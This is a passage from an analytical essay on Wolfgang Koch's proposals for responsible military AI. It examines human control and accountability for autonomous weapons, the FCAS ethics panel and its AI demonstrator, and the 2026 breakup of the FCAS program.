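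Another of Koch's remarks in the same interview makes this reply harder to accept. He says that an AI once beat a Go master with an unexpected move, that a box of rules might have lost it the game, and that with drone swarms "you have to let the AI off the leash". Rieks answers that a non-deterministic system breaks the principles of aviation certification, and wants a limiting box that stops the AI when it does something it shouldn't. In 2021, Koch had himself proposed containing data-driven algorithms. The two positions are compatible if the box fixes the permitted targets and area and leaves the AI free to choose its maneuvers. However, the Go program surprised its opponent while following a complete set of rules. No such set exists for a battlefield, where a surprising maneuver can send debris onto a school.

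One of the officers in the study by Hofstetter and Verbovszky saw little new here. This officer compared AI to a guided missile, which its user can no longer steer but must still answer for, and to troops a commander sends to take a position ten kilometers away. But troops share responsibility with their commander. They can refuse to fire if they see civilians in the next village, and a court can try them if they don't refuse. When software replaces them, their share of the responsibility must pass to someone else or disappear.

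### How long one decision lasts

Hofstetter and Verbovszky attribute people's discomfort with the delay between activation and effect largely to a psychological preference for decisions with quick results. The delay also matters in practice because the facts can change in the meantime.

Suppose a ship's missile defense system encounters an innocent aircraft that it would mistake for a missile once every 1,000 hours on average. If such encounters are random, the probability of at least one in t hours is 1 − e^(−t/1000), which is 0.1% for one hour, 2.4% for a day and 51% for 30 days. If the system covers twice the area with the same traffic density, the probability rises to 4.7% for a day and 76% for 30 days. The commander switches the system on in the same way each time, but leaving it on for a month makes a mistaken attack more likely than not.

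A commander who knows these figures can still answer for the choice. But the figures go out of date, which is the more serious difficulty. If evacuation flights begin and such aircraft become ten times as frequent, the daily risk rises from 2.4% to 21%, and the system keeps running. The commander can therefore answer for the result on the basis of the original decision only while its assumptions hold, or while someone is checking them and can switch the system off. The assumptions might hold for hours on the open sea, but only for minutes over a town, where people come and go all the time.

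Koch doesn't specify limits on the use of a frigate's automatic defense, but he gives the example that a commander won't switch it on when arriving in the port of Kiel during its sailing festival. He would probably leave exact limits to each mission's rules of engagement.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for treaty rules that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the kind of target, the duration, the area, the scale of use and the presence of civilians, and would require human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. A frigate's defense against missiles at sea could meet most of these conditions. Koch and the ICRC differ mainly on intervention, since he accepts cases in which nobody can intervene.

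ICRC (2026) proposed elements for a binding instrument in an August working paper, and in November ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The UN talks in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, without agreement on binding rules. They operated by consensus, so any country could block a deal. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the participants agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and that the instrument's content and legal status remain open. By the midpoint of the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign had counted 98 countries in favor of a binding instrument, according to the headline of its *98 States support a legally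 binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Koch had called the hope for arms control "honorable" but unrealistic, because digital technology spreads almost without restriction and also has civilian uses. The outcome in Geneva was consistent with his pessimism, but the obstacle was opposition from a few powerful states rather than the spread of technology. He does not reject treaties, and the 2021 paper quotes an article he wrote with Hofstetter and Friedrich Graf von Westphalen that calls for binding standards and international agreements on such weapons.

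### Rules of engagement in software

Without a treaty, much depends on national rules of engagement (RoE). Koch calls building these rules into the system "RoE Compliance by Design". He thinks the rules can become so complex that officers fighting at machine speed will need "synthetic legal advisors", programs that identify the permitted options.

This conflicts less than it seems to with his view that nobody can formalize human action, because a program can rule options out without deciding which remaining option is right. It can easily check whether a target lies inside a protected area. Proportionality is harder to check, because it requires weighing expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. A commander can set a limit, say an expected loss of less than one civilian life, and the program can apply it. If a strike has a 10% chance of killing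 a family of four, the expected loss is 0.4 lives, so the program lists the strike as permitted. Whether to take that chance is still a moral question, and the commander's limit was itself a moral judgment.

Koch stated a similar position in 2024. He thinks algorithms can already determine what complies with the law and the rules of engagement, but finds it much harder to support a soldier in "developing a feeling for the situation and remaining morally intact". He considers the law only an "ethical minimum". But he is too confident that algorithms can determine legal compliance, since proportionality is part of the law. A tired officer may also mistake "permitted" for "right", a form of the overreliance that Koch wants training to prevent.

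In the same interview he uses two German laws to show that society is undecided about algorithms. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law on shooting down hijacked airliners in 2006, and he reads this as a ban on turning such decisions into algorithms. He says the court did not challenge the law on distributing scarce intensive care beds, though he considers that law an algorithm too. His reading of the 2006 ruling is doubtful, because the court objected above all to the state killing innocent passengers, which would violate their dignity whether a rule or a minister's judgment led to it.

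### Norms or values

An engineer who builds in more than the law requires needs a source for the additional requirements. Koch prefers norms to values because he fears that the state will start to police beliefs. Hofstetter and Verbovszky start from values, applying the IEEE 7000 standard to GhostPlay, a Bundeswehr-funded project on AI for fast military decisions. Hofstetter leads the project's work on values, so she is presenting her own method.

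The worked example is a hypothetical "Smart Gepard", a retired anti-aircraft tank that AI would operate without its crew of three. The people affected first consider the system's consequences, the relevant moral duties, and its influence on its users' character. A specialist called a value lead then groups their answers under core values. One of these is human dignity, and one way to respect it is to require a person to authorize fire. The designers turn this requirement into testable functions: a display of the probability that the target is legitimate, a countdown of the time left to fire usefully, and a button. Finally, they look for what could go wrong, such as the countdown failing on unfamiliar data.

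This is more concrete than anything in Koch's paper, and the example may conflict with it. Koch accepts full automation for defense against air attack, which would be the Smart Gepard's task, yet here the analysis of values leads to a button for authorizing fire. Hofstetter and Verbovszky leave open other ways to authorize fire, and advance approval might satisfy both sides. The display would also need careful interpretation. If each target has a 98.9% probability of being legitimate and errors are independent, the chance of attacking at least one illegitimate target in 100 engagements is 67%.

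Koch's preference for norms has an advantage in setting priorities. Hofstetter and Verbovszky say that the ranking of values must take account of the manufacturer's mission and justified economic interests, whereas a manufacturer has no such influence over the ban on attacking civilians. But the law alone doesn't specify that an engineer should add a countdown. Koch recognizes this and recommends that defense companies adopt binding standards for responsible design and write them into their supply contracts, with penalties or termination for breaches.

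## The Future Combat Air System: how the paper was used and what followed

Koch had a chance to try his requirements on a real weapons program, the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). France and Germany began it, Spain joined later, and the air forces planned to have it in service by 2040. In the 2021 paper, Koch presents FCAS as his European example of hyperwar and describes it as a "system-of-systems" of crewed and uncrewed aircraft protecting European airspace. A new fighter would fly with drones called remote carriers, which would protect the pilot, scout ahead and attack targets.

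A data network called the Air Combat Cloud would connect these aircraft. It matters more to Koch's argument than the fighter does, because the fusion happens there. *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) explains that the cloud distributes, checks and fuses the sensors' data and uses it to manage sensors, aircraft, communication links and weapons "at machine speed". Cognitive and volitive assistance would both run on it. A pilot ordering a distant drone to strike would know the target mainly through the picture the cloud produces, and would also depend on the cloud to carry out the order.

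### An advisory panel that Airbus helped to found

Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE set up the FCAS working group in 2019. Koch and Thomas Grohs, who was Airbus's chief engineer for FCAS, chronicle its work in *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* (2023). At its first meeting, in September 2019, the group decided to work transparently and concentrate on engineering, and in April 2020 it turned to standards and certification. In its joint statement, FCAS Forum's *Ethics of defence*, the group promises the developers ethical requirements and a process for implementing them. The group wanted to determine which role in FCAS must irrevocably belong to a human and how engineers could ensure this.

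The FCAS Forum's website, *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, lists the group's 16 members. Three work for Airbus and one, Koch, for Fraunhofer. The others include security researchers, a Foreign Office official, the theologian Ellen Ueberschär and the writer Nora Bossong. The mostly German group was discussing how to control a system that France and Spain would also use, but nobody on the list represents a French or Spanish ministry or research institute. The joint statement called for involving both countries in good time.

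The panel was advisory, and its published statements give it no power to reject a design, stop a contract or make Airbus respond to a recommendation. Its independence is also a concern, because Airbus co-founded it, commissioned its main project and was to build much of the system under discussion. Under these conditions, even honest experts can improve a weapon's reputation without having any effect on its design.

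Fraunhofer FKIE answers that the panel is independent, its members are unpaid and bound only by their conscience, and the website makes the proceedings transparent. The lack of pay removes one conflict of interest, but some members' employers stood to earn money from FCAS, and Koch's own institute received the contract for the main project. Public disagreement with Airbus would be better evidence of independence, but the minutes of the March 2023 meeting, FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023), contain none. They summarize most of the discussion without naming the speakers.

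### Who took up the argument

The working group's website hosts a copy of the 2021 paper but omits it from its list of publications, FCAS Forum's *Articles & Interviews*. Most of the documented citations are by Koch, who cites the group's website, Ueberschär's speech at its first meeting, and an article on FCAS that Koch wrote for Behörden Spiegel with Florian Keisinger, an Airbus manager on the panel. He also thanks General Rieks and the panel member Frank Sauer for their exchanges with him. The paper therefore draws partly on the group's discussions, so similarities between the two do not show that the paper influenced the group.

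Koch made some of the paper's argument earlier. In cpm's *FCAS Herausforderungen* (2019), an article for a meeting on FCAS, he demanded that AI be capable of "self-criticism" and warned soldiers against blind trust.

Koch kept repeating the argument after 2021, though this doesn't show that anyone else had adopted it. The working group's chronology lists a talk with almost the same title as the paper at a NATO research symposium in October 2021. His December 2021 essay for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung cites the paper and repeats its call for public analyses of controllability and accountability. The 2022 paper on the demonstrator also cites it. In 2024, Koch still argued that AI aggravates old questions of soldierly responsibility without raising fundamentally new ones.

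There is little evidence that others adopted the paper's ideas. The March 2023 minutes cover many of the same subjects, including the human role and doubts about applying the IEEE 7000 standard to FCAS, but do not mention the paper. The 2024 interview with Rieks and Koch in Ethics and Armed Forces does not mention it either. Rieks agrees with Koch on many of these subjects, but Koch thanks him in the paper, so some of the ideas may originally have been Rieks's.

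Airbus (2023) comes closest to adopting something from the paper, though it credits the panel instead. Airbus writes that, "building on this guidance", AI in the Air Combat Cloud will recommend actions and a human will validate them. When operations move fast, the human will only decide whether to veto the recommended actions.

A recommendation that an officer has no time to examine lapses if it needs approval, but goes ahead if the officer has only a veto. If the AI makes 20 recommendations a minute and the officer can examine eight, a veto rule lets the other 12 go ahead. If 5% of those are wrong, the system takes a mistaken action every 100 seconds on average. That may be tolerable for a sensor, but for weapons, accountable responsibility would require someone to have decided in advance when the veto rule applies, and to answer for its error rate. When presenting the panel, Reimund Neugebauer,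 then president of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, had set the stricter goal of "full human control" at all times and under all circumstances.

### What the operator sees in the Ethical AI Demonstrator

The working group's most concrete project was a simulator. The group decided in April 2021 to build it, and that August Airbus commissioned Fraunhofer FKIE and the company Data Machine Intelligence Solutions to develop it with former fighter pilots, Airbus engineers and panel members. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's announcement, *Explainable AI* (2021), the project was meant to lay the foundations for certification and ethical approval of FCAS, with the first tangible results promised by the end of 2021.

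German Air Force officers helped define the scenarios. In one that Koch and Grohs presented, the mission is to destroy an enemy power relay station near Affoltern in Switzerland. The enemy has concentrated truck-mounted SA-22 air defense batteries there, which have both missiles and guns and need about four to six seconds from acquiring a target to launching. They are hard to identify because many civilian and friendly military trucks look similar, and a tarpaulin can hide the weapons. The make of the truck is not a reliable sign either, because some SA-22s are mounted on German trucks.

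The user plays the operator of the sensors on a drone flying ahead of the fighter. According to the 2022 paper, the simulated search works as follows:

1. The AI marks possible enemy vehicles on the screen and shows the type of each one and how certain the classification is.
2. The operator can open a dialog with an enlarged image, in which the software highlights the features that the AI recognized.
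3. The dialog shows which sensor tipped the scales, and how confident the system is in each kind of sensor.
4. The software checks the target against the rules of engagement as far as a fixed algorithm can, and the operator confirms the result.

The operator also does the task without AI, for comparison. Koch wanted the simulation to reproduce the stress of a real mission and to stop soldiers from confirming recommendations without weighing them. He noted that in the 2022 setup only the AI designated targets, which he thought "could be seen critical, even unethical".

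An example with invented numbers shows why the operator's role is important. Suppose the drone sees 500 trucks, of which 10 carry an SA-22. The AI recognizes 90% of the batteries and mistakes 2% of the other trucks for batteries. It marks 9 batteries and about 10 harmless trucks, so a marked truck has a 48% chance of being a battery. An operator who confirmed every mark would attack more harmless trucks than batteries, even though the AI classifies nearly 98% of the trucks correctly.

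The wording on the display could make this worse. Koch cites military reporting terms in which "possibly" means a probability below 30%, "likely" 30% to 90%, and "probable" above 90%. The marked truck would count as "likely", as would one with an 89% chance of being a battery. He also points out that a numerical threshold for attacking might imply that hitting two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable.

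Tests with the demonstrator could have measured whether operators find the harmless trucks among the marked ones, and how long it takes them. To separate the benefit of the explanations from that of the marks, the testers would need to compare three groups: one without AI, one that sees only the marks, and one that also gets the explanations. They would also need to record how often operators open the dialog, since it is optional and operators have good reason to skip it when a battery can fire within six seconds.

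Koch and Grohs list version 1.0 of the simulator for October 2022 and version 2.0 for March 2023. Their slides, the 2022 paper, the 2023 minutes and the 2024 interview contain no test results, not even the number of people who tried the system, though Airbus may have results it hasn't released. In the interview, Koch described the demonstrator as a way to find requirements and teach soldiers what AI can and can't do, which is useful but far from certification. He had called the early work a "quantum leap" in the literal sense, meaning the smallest possible step.

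The minutes of March 2023 also show that much was still undecided. Participants asked whether an AI has to understand a rule or only comply with it, and which decisions it should be allowed to make. They cited the Patriot air defense system, which by their account had used highly automated functions for 30 years "without raising any significant questions". But a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, which suggests that the system did raise significant questions.

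### The Airbus engineers' checklist

In *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, Azzano, Boria and seven Airbus colleagues asked how ethics and law would affect the technical design, without using Koch's philosophy. They identified eight uses of AI, including mission planning, target recognition and cheaper maintenance, and concluded that they could not sort these neatly into ethical and unethical uses because they depend on one another.

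They then tried ALTAI, a checklist for trustworthy AI from an expert group set up by the European Commission, on target recognition. About 90% of the questions they tried were fully applicable, but that doesn't mean the system passed them. For example, a question about whether someone can trace a decision afterward also applies to a system that keeps no records, even though that system would fail it.

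The engineers tested only two of the checklist's seven headings, transparency and accountability. They left human oversight and technical robustness for later, although Koch's technical controllability depends mainly on these two. The public version of the white paper is shortened and omits the engineers' comments on the individual questions. The engineers don't explain how a weapon could satisfy one of the principles behind the checklist, that AI should neither cause nor exacerbate harm, though they leave open whether the list needs adapting for defense.

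Still, the engineers reached many of the same requirements as Koch, including predictable behavior, thorough verification, a clear concept of human accountability, and a design linked to the rules of engagement. They started from fundamental rights and aviation safety, which supports the view that an engineer can accept Koch's demands without accepting natural law.

They are more cautious than Koch about automation. They want meaningful human control, either in or on the loop, at the most important points of the design, whereas he considers those two categories too narrow. They also warn that faster decisions could escalate a fight, because each side would see its window of opportunity shrinking. Koch mentions this instability only briefly, comparing it to flash crashes on financial markets.

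### Koch's own recommendations as a yardstick

The 2021 paper ends with four recommendations for planning military AI. FCAS made some progress on them, mostly on those that required the least from the companies.

| Recommendation | What the FCAS effort produced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train ethical competence systematically | A demonstrator that soldiers could train on, and a three-day course on value-based engineering | Begun |
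| Make military AI acceptable to soldiers' consciences and to society | Discussions with officers, churches and foundations, but no published evidence of acceptance | Not shown |
| Analyze controllability and accountability publicly and verifiably | A website, minutes and a shortened white paper, but no test data | Partly met |
| Bind suppliers to standards, with sanctions | No publicly known FCAS contract with such terms | No sign of it |

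Koch wanted Innere Führung to guide the ethical training, and a simulator and a short course fall well short of that.

The third is the most useful for outsiders because it would let them check the rest. The working group was unusually open for a weapons program, but outsiders can read only that its members discussed object recognition in March 2023, not how well the AI recognized objects. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold a sensor's range, but a weaker reason to withhold how many operators noticed a planted error with and without an explanation on the screen.

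The fourth recommendation would have made up for the panel's lack of power. If the governments had written the panel's requirements into their contracts, Airbus and its suppliers would have had to meet them whatever they thought of the panel. Koch left this recommendation out of the 2022 demonstrator paper without explaining why, though the paper repeats the other three almost unchanged.

### After the breakup

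On June 8, 2026, Germany and France gave up the joint fighter, reportedly for industrial reasons. According to *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*, an AFP report in Space War, the decision followed months of tension between Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault. Koch had predicted that such projects would hardly be politically, socially and financially feasible without public analyses of controllability and accountability. The breakup does not support this prediction, because the companies' dispute was not about ethics.

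A German official said that work on the networking core would continue. However, Sprenger (2026) reported that week in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* that the existing FCAS contracts were due to end in 2026 and that the companies were asking the German government to keep paying for the development of a new fighter. It is unclear whether the partner countries have since agreed to fund a common cloud. Koch's requirements would still apply to such a cloud, since fusion and the chains of command would run on it whichever fighter each country flies. With separate fighters, engineers would also have to know whose rules of engagement the software should check if, for example, a German drone supplied the picture for a French strike.

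Airbus quickly formed a new consortium, Team Gen 6, with the missile manufacturer MBDA and six German companies. A group of Spanish firms joined the effort, according to Singsit (2026) in *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse*. By late October, Airbus was seeking a deal with Britain, Japan and Italy, according to the headline of Euronews' *Airbus will Kampfflugzeug-Deal mit Großbritannien, Japan und Italien nach Rivalen-Aus* (2026). On November 17, Linnemann (2026) wrote in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* that the supplier of Germany's next fighter was still undecided, and reported criticism from Italy.

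Team Gen 6 appears to have made no public commitment to the working group's requirements. The two are linked through Michael Schoellhorn, the head of Airbus's defense division, who welcomed the working group to its March 2023 meeting and presented the plans for the consortium in 2026. Koch spoke of the working group as active in 2024, but the newest minutes on its website are from March 2023, and its present status is unclear.

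Koch's ideas are still most visible at Fraunhofer. Its undated page *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)* describes a research area that aims for "ethical and legal compliance by design", technical controllability, and a principle of responsibility that goes beyond having a human in the loop. The research builds on earlier work on future air combat systems, but the page doesn't mention FCAS or Airbus. FKIE is a Fraunhofer institute, so the organization is continuing its own work.
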